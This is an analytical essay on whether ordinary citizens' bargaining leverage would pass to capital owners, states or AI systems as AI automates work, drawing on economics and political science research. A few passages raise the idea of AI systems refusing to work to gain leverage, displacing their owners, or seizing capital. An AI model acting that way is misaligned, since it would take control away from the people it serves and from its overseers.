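# Who ends up holding the leverage citizens lose: elites, states or AI systems

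## What leverage do citizens have, and how could AI take it away?

Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers who follow orders. This dependence gives people who hold no office the leverage to win concessions such as wages, schools, pensions and the vote. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that workers and soldiers do now. Some writers on AI and politics argue that ordinary people would then lose influence even if no constitution changed, but they disagree about who would gain that influence.

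Leverage is the ability to win concessions from the powerful by withdrawing something they need. How much a group has depends on what a ruler or employer would lose if the group stopped cooperating. Leverage is narrower than power, which Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, following Max Weber, defines as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, even when others resist. Citizens can do well without leverage under a kind ruler, but they have to rely on it when the ruler is not kind.

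### What people can withhold

Citizens' clearest source of leverage is their work. Employers lose output every day that workers strike, and a skilled worker who quits may take those skills to a competitor. In *When We Are No Longer Needed*, von Knebel (2025) argues that both threats fail once AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are cheaper and better than the workers they could replace.

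Citizens have leverage over governments that depend on their taxes. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), reviewing research on why democracies arose, describes how taxpayers demanded the vote when rulers raised taxes to pay for wars. Labor still bears much of the tax burden. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites a model by Casas and Torres (2024) in which tax receipts shrink relative to output as automation advances, because machines replace the inputs that yield the most tax at existing rates. The paper's own estimates for Europe, however, have AI raising both output and tax revenue. Even if revenue rises, a government that collects it from machines no longer needs its citizens to earn it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such a government would lose its reason to look after them, as some oil states have.

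Citizens also have leverage because the state needs them to serve it. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights to the men they called up, and von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Police officers and clerks have similar leverage, since an order has no effect until somebody carries it out. Stead and Hobbs list people's role in the armed forces and their cooperation in governance alongside labor and market power as things that have given people a stake in the structures they live under, and they think automation could undermine all of them. People who lose their wages would probably lose their market power too, because most customers get their money from work.

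A vote creates a legal claim that the loser must leave office, whereas other kinds of leverage work by taking something away from a ruler. The claim holds if officials count honestly, if soldiers refuse to keep the loser in place, and if the loser expects strikes, unpaid taxes and unrest after trying to stay. Courts, parties and habit also matter a great deal, and in a settled democracy hardly anyone thinks about a general strike on election night. But judges, like voters, need other people to obey them. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) points out that a rich elite has a standing incentive to mount a coup against a democracy that redistributes its wealth, and that this incentive grows with inequality. Voting rights could outlast the other kinds of leverage, perhaps for a long time, but they would then rest on law and goodwill.

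### Why elites gave people the vote

If the power of votes depends on other leverage, the history of the franchise should show it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 to people who could be expected to tax them. Taxes did rise, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. The paper argues that the elite feared revolution and that no lesser concession would have been believable.

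The elite cannot credibly promise to keep sharing its wealth with the poor. The poor threaten the elite only in some years, when they are organized and angry. The elite can hand out money in those years, but it has no reason to continue once the threat passes, and the poor know this. Extending the vote solves this problem by giving a poor majority permanent control over the tax rate.

Invented numbers can illustrate their equations. Average income is 100. Four people in five are poor and earn 50 each, while the rest earn 300. The highest workable tax takes half of every income and shares the proceeds equally, which raises a poor person's income to 75. (Above that rate, people move their capital into production at home that nobody can tax.) A revolution in a dangerous year always succeeds but destroys 48 percent of the economy, leaving each poor person with 65 a year. The poor therefore prefer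 democracy to revolution, and revolution to doing nothing. Handouts from the elite also raise their income to 75, but only in dangerous years; in quiet ones it falls back to 50. If people value next year's income at nine tenths of this year's, the poor prefer handouts to revolution only when danger recurs in more than about 56 percent of years. If it recurs less often, the elite must extend the vote or lose everything in a revolution.

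Poor people who are organized well enough to threaten the elite nearly all the time are therefore *less* likely to get the vote, because the ongoing threat makes the promise of handouts credible. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the period, set up a welfare state.

Their model doesn't include AI, but suppose automated policing made revolt so destructive that only 40 percent of the economy survived it. A poor person would then get 50 from a revolution, which is what he already has. The threat of revolt would disappear, and the elite would not have to concede the vote or the handouts.

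The economic account depends as much on industrial elites' need for productive people as it does on fear. Landowners could live on the labor of unschooled farmworkers, and the landowners' wealth was easy to seize and divide. A car factory is hard to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere, which limits taxes and makes democracy less frightening to the rich. Factory owners also gained from an educated workforce, so they benefited somewhat from tax-funded schools.

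Von Knebel puts more weight on this side, and on armies, than on revolt. He thinks it unlikely that fear of overthrow drove the rise of democracy, and cites the weak correlation across countries between armed citizens and democratic government. That correlation is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because a crowd in the capital can frighten a government without many guns, and even a revolt that the government can put down does it damage (a reply that von Knebel reports himself). Across countries, unequal landholding goes with less democratization, as one would expect if elites fear redistribution, but unequal incomes go with more, which is awkward for the theory.

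Other explanations give leverage a smaller role. Elites may have come to hold different values, rival factions within the elite may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform to suit itself. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but argue that the threat of revolution was the main reason the poor got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If democracy came mainly from changed values, it could survive the end of the need for workers, but if it came mainly from elites' fear of citizens and need for them, AI could remove both.

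### How much leverage citizens have now

Citizens already have unequal influence. The best-known attempt to measure who gets what they want from the US government is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded the positions of powerful interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

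The opinions of average citizens predict policy reasonably well when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups into one regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other groups held neutral, a policy change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent Americans favored it, and about a 45 percent chance if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30 percent regardless of how many average citizens favored the change.

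Average and affluent citizens mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose wishes policy follows. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, simulated data with the same correlation between the two groups. He found that if the true coefficient for average citizens were about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method would still estimate it at essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. Gilens and Page reject the simulation, saying that his artificial data do not match theirs. Bashir also counted outcomes in the 185 cases where the two groups stood on opposite sides, and average citizens got their way 47 percent of the time. This is a useful correction to headlines about oligarchy, but it is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because average citizens favored the status quo more often in those disputes and the status quo usually wins anyway.

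The newest criticism concerns how Gilens earlier got around the correlation, by studying only proposals that one income group supported by at least 10 points more than another. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) argues that this creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Proposals with more support from the affluent than from the poor become law more often at any given level of support, but by construction they have relatively low support among the poor. Combining them with the proposals the poor like more makes it look as if support from the poor achieves nothing, even where more support goes with more adoption within each set. Enns finds that policy does follow the preferences of the public as a whole,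 even after accounting for interest groups.

Gelman (2026), a statistician who questioned Enns in the blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated"...*, doubts that this changes the political conclusion much, because Enns also finds that proposals do better when the affluent prefer them more than others do. Enns denies that this amounts to an advantage. He and Gelman agree that the data contain nothing about the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to that of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that policy tilts toward the rich but doesn't exclude everyone else. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2024) compared opinion with outcomes on about 3,000 policies across a broad group of countries and found that the rich had a slight edge.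 In a separate study of 32 European countries, they also find that policy matches the wishes of high-income voters more closely.

So it seems fair to conclude that ordinary citizens have some influence and the affluent have more. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, part of an exchange with Enns, Gilens points out that a group can get the policies it favors without influencing them, because those who do have influence happen to agree. This distinction matters well beyond American politics. Citizens without leverage would get the policies they favor only when those with influence happened to agree.

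### What a cheap substitute does

A toy model, offered only as an illustration, shows how AI could reduce leverage before it takes anyone's job. A group's leverage is at most the lower of two amounts, namely what the group contributes and what it would cost to replace it:

leverage ≤ min(contribution, replacement cost)

Suppose workers contribute 100 to their employer and would cost 300 to replace. If they walked out, the employer would do without them and lose 100 rather than spend 300, so they can extract up to 100. If AI cuts the replacement cost to 20, the employer will concede at most 20, because beyond that it is cheaper to replace them. The workers have then lost four fifths of their leverage, even if they all keep their jobs and still produce 100.

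The formula gives the most leverage a group can have. Most groups have less, because strikes and revolts need organization. The replacement cost also covers every obstacle to switching, including delay, retraining, lawsuits and angry customers, so laws and unions can raise it. It is the cost of replacing the whole group. Employers could always replace one striker, but not all of them within days. Software that runs in thousands of copies might make that possible. The same reasoning applies to soldiers and officials, who can withhold obedience rather than output.

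All of this assumes that the cost of replacing workers will fall a long way across most kinds of work, which is disputed. Von Knebel, though worried, grants that earlier technologies sometimes gave workers more leverage by making them more productive. He also doubts, in *Tearing at the Seams?*, that drones will entirely replace people in defense in the near term. In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 percent below that of their peers. That gap is real, but the labor market otherwise still depends on human work. Employment figures are a late signal, however. If the toy model is roughly right, workers would lose leverage before they lost jobs, and the loss would show up in pay settlements and failed strikes.

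### Who gets the difference

In the example, the workers have lost 80 units of leverage. We can use the same formula to work out where that leverage goes, which depends on who can now withhold the AI.

If many firms sell equally good AI at its running cost of 20, no supplier has leverage, because the buyer can switch between them at almost no cost. The employer or government that buys the AI keeps the 80. If there is only one supplier, it can charge more than 20, but the workers hold its price down while they are still available, because the buyer can go back to them. After a few years their skills and organizations may be gone, and the supplier can then demand nearly the whole 100 by threatening to switch the system off. If the AI itself can refuse to work, and nobody can retrain or replace it cheaply, the AI holds the leverage, and both the buyer and the supplier have to bargain with it.

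Accounts of the future differ over which of these cases to expect, so they name different recipients of the lost leverage: the owners of AI capital (the chips, data centers and models), states, AI companies, a handful of people who use obedient AI to seize control, or AI systems that displace even their owners, perhaps through a slow loss of human influence that some researchers call gradual disempowerment. The answer depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is whether alignment succeeds. An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what the people in charge of it want, and it is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and operators did not intend. Intent alignment keeps leverage in human hands but does not determine whose. The second assumption is how many powers compete. A world is unipolar if one state, company or AI system dominates and multipolar if several compete.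 This matters because a buyer who can choose among several suppliers has more leverage than a buyer with only one.

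## Would the owners of AI capital gain it?

If machines take over work that people do now, the money that employers pay in wages will go to someone else, probably the owners of the machines. The part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers is called the capital share. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put it at between 20 and 40 percent for most of the developed world's history. They argue that full automation would push it toward 100 percent, and that nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever is richest when that happens, or to their heirs. Income is not the same as leverage, so anyone who argues that owners would gain the leverage citizens lose also has to explain how wealth becomes influence.

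### When more machines help workers

As long as machines need people to run them, adding more machines lowers the return on each one and raises wages. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when falling returns and rising wages kept this process in check, but probably right about a future in which machines no longer need people to run them.

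The usual way to write this down is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity σ measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, σ is 2. When workers and owners are each paid what they add at the margin, the formula gives

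capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Suppose the capital share starts at 35 percent, so that owners get 0.54 for every 1 that workers get, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2, that ratio grows tenfold and the capital share reaches about 84 percent. If σ is 0.5, the ratio shrinks a hundredfold and the share falls to about 0.5 percent. (At exactly 1, it stays at 35.)

Wages rise in both cases, but they rise more where capital takes the larger share. They grow by a factor of about 4.2 if σ is 2 and about 2.3 if σ is 0.5. So a falling labor share need not make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates, using data from twelve industrialized countries, that further automation would lower labor's share and raise average wages, but also widen inequality because few people own much capital.

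Workers can lose leverage even as their wages rise. If σ is 0.5 and every worker left for good, output would drop to zero however many machines there were, and the owners would lose all their income. If σ is 2, the owners would lose 65 percent of their income if the workers left before the hundredfold rise in capital, but only about 16 percent if they left after it. The owners could then manage without the workers, even though wages would have quadrupled.

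Past evidence favors a low σ. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. Those studies end in 2017 and measure machines that needed operators. The capital share can also become high even if σ stays below 1. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which the weights depend on the share of tasks that capital performs, so the capital share can rise as AI takes over more tasks.

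### How far the capital share could rise

The most careful case for a capital share near 100 percent comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means knowing how to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as energy or food, without which growth would stall, and supplementary work, such as live performance, without which growth could continue. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output in the simplest case becomes

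Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute that machines would need to reproduce all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers together earn AH, which is what their labor saves in compute, so their share of income is H/(Q + H). H is fixed and Q keeps growing. Labor's share therefore goes to zero, even though wages do not.

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at between 10^15 and 10^18. On those figures, eight billion brains together have more capacity than all the computers, and compute would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold before labor's share fell to half. He expects it to grow far more than that in the long run. Better algorithms would make the share fall to half sooner by reducing the compute needed to match human work.

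Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot earn less than they did before AGI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before. He acknowledges that this fails if the zone has to outbid data centers for land and energy. Even where the argument holds, it shows only that wages are protected. His paper's title comes from his observation that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas after AGI nobody would notice much.

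*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, points out that savers fund new machines only if the return compensates them for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, and covers the value the machines lose. AI hardware may lose 30 percent a year, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. In that case, people would stop adding capital if the return fell below roughly 33 percent, and capital's share of income would settle at perhaps 70 or 80 percent.

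In the earlier example, if the economy starts with capital worth three years of output and σ is 2, the return before depreciation falls from nearly 12 percent to below 5 percent by the time capital has grown a hundredfold. Savers would have stopped adding capital long before then, unless AI also made the machines much more productive or much cheaper to build. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen through robot factories that copy themselves. It is unclear whether such gains would outpace obsolescence, since the same progress drives both. The last 20 percent of national income hardly matters for leverage. Workers who receive a fifth of national income would still have some leverage, though much less than workers who receive two thirds.

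Another reply is that people will keep finding work. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* notes that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 percent did two centuries later, and that new occupations absorbed the rest. It predicts that people will keep paying for human art, company and podcasts. They may well do so, but these jobs are what Restrepo calls supplementary work. He finds that such work pays less than it would cost to automate, and by definition the economy can grow without more of it. A strike by podcasters, for example, would not interrupt the power supply.

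### What money could buy

Owners might gain even if their share of income stayed the same, because each dollar could do more. Talent is harder to buy than factories. A rich person who knows nothing about rockets can't easily tell a great rocket engineer from one who is merely confident. Great engineers are also scarce, and many care more about the project than the pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and gave it more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead.

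AI workers would remove most of these obstacles. An investor who found one excellent AI engineer could run ten thousand copies of it, and none of them would turn down the work for a more inspiring mission. Venture capitalists, who now have to persuade founders to take their money, could fund hundreds of AI-run companies directly.

The same change would close the main routes to wealth for people without money. Founders and scientists rise because they have abilities the rich need and cannot copy. Once anyone can rent those abilities, a poor person's talent adds little to what a rich person already has, and a family's place in society could depend on what its ancestors owned when the change came. Politics would probably stay open longer than business or science, since voters may insist on human candidates.

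Trammell and Patel describe how the gap would keep growing. They use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they suggest that income inequality might level off at around 0.95. If the rich save more or earn higher returns, it doesn't level off. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

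Fast growth makes small differences in saving matter sooner. If one family reinvests 90 percent of its returns and another reinvests 60 percent, the ratio between their fortunes doubles every 48 years at a 5 percent return, but in a little over six years at 50 percent. Today, heirs may spend a fortune or new founders may overtake it, but in a fully automated economy there would be no new human founders, and heirs could tie up the money in trusts.

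This argument is stronger about the poor than about the rich. If everyone with money can hire the same AI engineers and investment advisers, hiring them gives no rich person an edge over another. Even if money buys results, there could still be many owners who check one another.

### Who the owners are

Some owners of AI capital have much better prospects than others. Wossnig separates the ordinary return on machines that competitors can also build from the extra profit, or rent, on AI software that competitors cannot copy.

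People who own chips and data centers mostly earn an ordinary return on them. These assets lose value fast, so owners must keep reinvesting to hold their position. But when computing power is scarce, their ability to switch the machines off gives them leverage out of proportion to their profits. Restrepo expects most income to go to this group eventually.

Shareholders in AI companies have a claim on the rent for as long as it lasts. Ordinary savers often can't buy shares while these companies are growing fastest, because the companies are still private and sell only to founders, early staff and large investors. The fraction of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of technology that outsiders find hard to assess.

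Landowners may not get a windfall soon, even though nobody can make more land. Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and Trammell and Patel think it could take a very long time for that to change, even if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the planet. Ordinary homeowners are worse placed. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually the house they live in, and a modest house in Kansas City isn't useful for building robots. Homes also come with little land for their price. The median American home costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture.

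Pension savers own shares in AI companies through funds. They would benefit from rising dividends but have almost no say in the companies, because the funds' managers usually cast the votes.

Stock ownership is already very uneven. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that households held. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. The average household in the top 1 percent therefore had about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock.

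Some of the gains from automation may never reach shareholders in the country where it happens. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) assumes in its baseline that domestic households receive only 45 percent of the gains that go to capital, though this figure is not a measurement. The rest can stay inside firms or go to managers, suppliers and foreign investors. An executive who decides which customers a data center serves may also have more leverage than the thousands of people who own it.

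### How wealth becomes political power

Rich people can buy influence directly. The investor Paul Graham, quoted in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, lists ways to do this: tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons and buying up news media. He adds that most technology billionaires still do none of this, though he can no longer say so of all of them. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) describes a loop in which the wealthy win low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement, which make them wealthier. He thinks AI would have done much less damage in the America of the 1950s, which had steeper taxes and stricter regulation. On this view, the same technology would give owners more power in some countries than in others.

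Owners also have leverage in the strict sense, because they can still threaten to build their next factory elsewhere, as industrialists have long done. Trammell and Patel expect automation to strengthen this threat. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, since they would not need a skilled workforce nearby. Higher returns would also let owners shift their capital faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she sends all new investment to the other, that country will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after most of a decade at a 5 percent return, but in under a year at 100 percent. A tax haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

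Gilens and Page's data do not cover very rich people, which makes it hard to measure how much influence over policy they can buy. The case for billionaire influence therefore rests more on examples than on statistics.

Great wealth does not always bring political power. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the government arrested him in 2003 and then broke up his oil company. He had money to spend on politics but did not control the police. In a democracy, a politician who takes a donor's money still needs votes, and rival billionaires often pay for opposing campaigns. Krugman allows that the shock of AI might provoke a revolt against oligarchy. People with political power can refuse an owner's money, or take it and then ignore him, so an owner who needs the state's protection has less leverage over it than his fortune suggests.

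### What could stop the owners

The main weakness in the case for owners is that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. *Dos Capital* objects that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that governments will respect claims to whole galaxies, while proposing that the same governments tax the claimants heavily. It quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. His worry is that AI systems might take capital from its owners altogether. Stratechery, which starts from a more optimistic view, also expects ideas about property to change a good deal in a world of plenty.

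Trammell and Patel do think a democracy could redistribute. It would no longer need to let people keep large earnings as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They propose a steep tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners cannot escape it by moving abroad.

Economic Forces replies that owners could still escape the tax by saving less. If savers insist on 5 percent after tax and the government takes half of the return, an investment has to earn 10 percent before anyone will make it. Investments that would have earned between 5 and 10 percent aren't made, and workers lose wages because they have fewer machines to work with. This is a good argument against the tax during a long transition, when most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages become a smaller share of people's income, and the government could compensate workers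 out of the revenue. A consumption tax would discourage saving less than this tax does, as Trammell and Patel concede in a later note, but a flat one would not stop ownership from concentrating.

All of these taxes depend on a government that answers to voters, who may have lost the leverage to make it do so. Trammell and Patel's unusual response is that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that AI may put the means of destruction, such as engineered viruses, within reach of many people. They hope that some tamer version could give citizens a say. *Dos Capital* endorses a reply from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects humans' share of useful capacity for violence to fall to zero as well. He seems right about any state with a capable automated police force. Before then, a government facing millions of potential bioterrorists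 would be more likely to put them under surveillance than to give them a say.

Competition also threatens owners, because AI companies that have to sell at running cost earn little for their shareholders. How much they earn also depends on how closely free models follow the best ones. Trammell and Patel note that the inventors of a new technology have usually kept only a small part of the gains. Railroads, for example, enriched the people who shipped goods on them more than the people who built them. Wossnig is less sure that the profits would vanish. In his baseline, AI rents take a constant eighth of output. He calls this conservative because AI firms that gain pricing power and take over whole jobs might collect a quarter, or in the extreme nearly half.

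If competition did erase the profits from AI, the gains would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, perhaps chips or energy, to the businesses that use AI, and to consumers through lower prices. Workers would benefit from the lower prices too, but cheaper AI would also make them cheaper to replace, so they would lose leverage faster than under a monopoly.

The remaining option is to make everyone an owner. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances, top up small ones and make it easier for ordinary savers to invest in young companies. In Wossnig's simulations, wealth taxes reduce the Gini coefficient of wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, even after allowing for some avoidance and flight abroad, while an income tax that funds a universal basic income leaves wealth about as unequal as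 before. The size of that effect depends on the model's assumptions, but the difference between the two kinds of tax is plausible because only wealth taxes take from accumulated fortunes.

A one-time handout of shares probably wouldn't keep ownership widely spread. Some people would sell, others would save more, and large funds might offer better returns to anyone who handed over their capital. A government would have to keep redistributing, generation after generation. Even then, shareholders would have leverage only if they could act together to vote out a board or cut off a customer. Ten million people with a few shares each can't easily do either. A public fund could do it for them, but then whoever controlled the fund would have the leverage.

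## Would the state gain it?

Governments may have an advantage over owners of AI capital in gaining the leverage that citizens lose, because owners keep their property only if a government enforces their claims to it. But governments still need workers to earn the income they tax, and soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out orders. A state could do without its citizens only if AI removed both needs.

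*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how institutions could slowly stop needing people, suggests that democratic governments' dependence on their citizens may do more than elections to keep them responsive. If so, a country could keep holding elections after its government had lost most of its reasons to care about voters.

### Where the money comes from

The US federal government raised about $4.9 trillion in fiscal year 2024. Roughly half came from the individual income tax, just over a third from payroll taxes and about a tenth from the corporate income tax. Payroll taxes fall on earnings from work. If wages account for two thirds of individual income tax receipts, work supplied about two thirds of all federal revenue.

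*Position* cites a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labor:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how readily the taxable labor base shrinks. If ε is 1 and the capital share is 35 percent, the maximum is about 39 percent of GDP. If the capital share rises to 90 percent, the maximum drops to about 9 percent, which is less than federal spending alone in 2024 (about 23 percent). The government would have to tax something other than labor, most likely AI companies and the businesses that use their systems.

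If AI can do the work people do, the government would gain less from investing in them. Suppose it spends $10,000 on training a worker, which raises her pay by $2,000 a year for 30 years. If a quarter of the increase goes in tax, the government gets back $15,000, which is $5,000 more than it spent. If AI can do the same work and the training raises her pay by only $200 a year, the government gets back $1,500, so the extra tax would no longer justify the training.

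Relying on AI companies for most tax revenue would change whose refusal to pay matters. The government now relies on the people who file some 160 million tax returns. If five AI companies supplied 60 percent of its revenue in equal parts, a tax strike by households would do limited damage, but each company could cost the government 12 percent of its revenue by leaving.

*Position* proposes a surcharge on tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for AI use. It would apply to final consumers but not to sales between businesses. This could maintain government revenue for a while, and a government that taxes consumption needs consumers with money. But if people get most of their money from the government, they can't gain much leverage by refusing to pay some of it back in tax.

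### The intelligence curse

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, usually oil, rather than on taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put every government in this position.

In Drago and Laine's account, AI agents take over the work of junior staff first, since a company can save money simply by not hiring. Better systems then take over more senior jobs, and companies that keep their staff lose business to those that replace them. Income moves from workers to AI companies and the businesses that sell them land, electricity and chips. Governments tax these businesses instead of workers, so they no longer gain revenue from the schools, roads and safety nets that make ordinary people more productive, and they cut these services. People without wages lack the economic power to demand them back. Drago and Laine describe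 this as the end of a social contract under which the powerful look after people because they need them.

One reply is that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Most parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine accept this preference but doubt that a government with no use for educated workers would fund the school. Competition between countries could make things worse, because a government that taxed AI companies to give everyone a basic income might fall behind a rival that let them invest the money.

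In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also say they would conclude that the curse was taking hold if other countries' revenue came to resemble that of states that rely on oil or mining. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75 percent from oil. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average state's revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States is nowhere near the resource states' figures yet. But the sign is ambiguous, because Norway meets it and is one of the healthiest democracies in the world.

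Drago and Laine treat Norway as the best example of an escape from the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while states that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Countries can also diversify, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, or their rulers can spend on the public for fear of revolt, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine expect both routes to work less well with AI. AI won't run out as oil does, so rulers would lack that reason to develop other industries. Automated surveillance and drones would also give them less to fear from a revolt.

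*The Intelligence Curse* does not present the curse as inevitable. It acknowledges that culture and institutions change slowly, and that governments with an incentive to neglect people won't necessarily do so. As remedies, it proposes technology that protects against catastrophes without centralizing control, AI that ordinary people can use to stay economically relevant, and stronger democratic institutions.

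Drago and Laine's argument explains too much by revenue. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who pay comparatively little tax and don't serve in armies, partly because retired people vote and workers expect to be old one day. Drago and Laine do count voting as a separate reason for governments to care about people. So in a democracy, losing tax revenue from workers probably wouldn't end public spending unless votes also came to matter less. Researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether oil money makes votes matter less.

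### Did oil hold back democracy?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted how democratic a state was five years later. It covered 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. Ross controlled for a state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD. Greater reliance on oil exports predicted a lower score, by about 1.5 points for a state as reliant as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and sends less money directly to the government.

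The effect was smaller in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Large discoveries made no visible difference in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and adding this measure to his model reduced the effect of oil by 17 percent. Adding government spending, which can buy off discontent, reduced it by 7 percent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 percent. Most of the effect remains unexplained. The tax result is also hard to apply to AI because Ross counts taxes on companies together with taxes on people. A state that relied on taxing AI companies would look like an ordinary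 tax-funded democracy in his data.

A bigger problem is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross used a fixed-effects model, as he reports in a footnote. This kind of model compares each country only with itself over time, which is one way around the many differences between countries that nobody can measure.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and end up relying on oil, which would make that reliance a symptom of bad government rather than its cause. They collected data going back to 1800, used fixed effects and found no resource curse. They also followed 53 resource-reliant states over time and concluded that at most eight had suffered from one.

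Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found no strong evidence of a curse before then, but a pronounced curse afterwards, even with fixed effects. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo had no comparison group for their 53 states. Most of those states became more democratic, but states without oil moved much further toward democracy.

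Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who got the money. A few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms. This is persuasive, because oil profits can't prop up a ruler who never receives them. But it rests on a few decades of history, and Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, raise the possibility that the curse exists only in some periods and places. In Venezuela, for example, oil arguably paid for decades of democracy.

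If Andersen and Ross are right, a state would gain leverage from AI only if it captured the profits. Their result is about dictatorships remaining dictatorships, and it gives much less reason to expect that a windfall would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship.

### When the resource is labor itself

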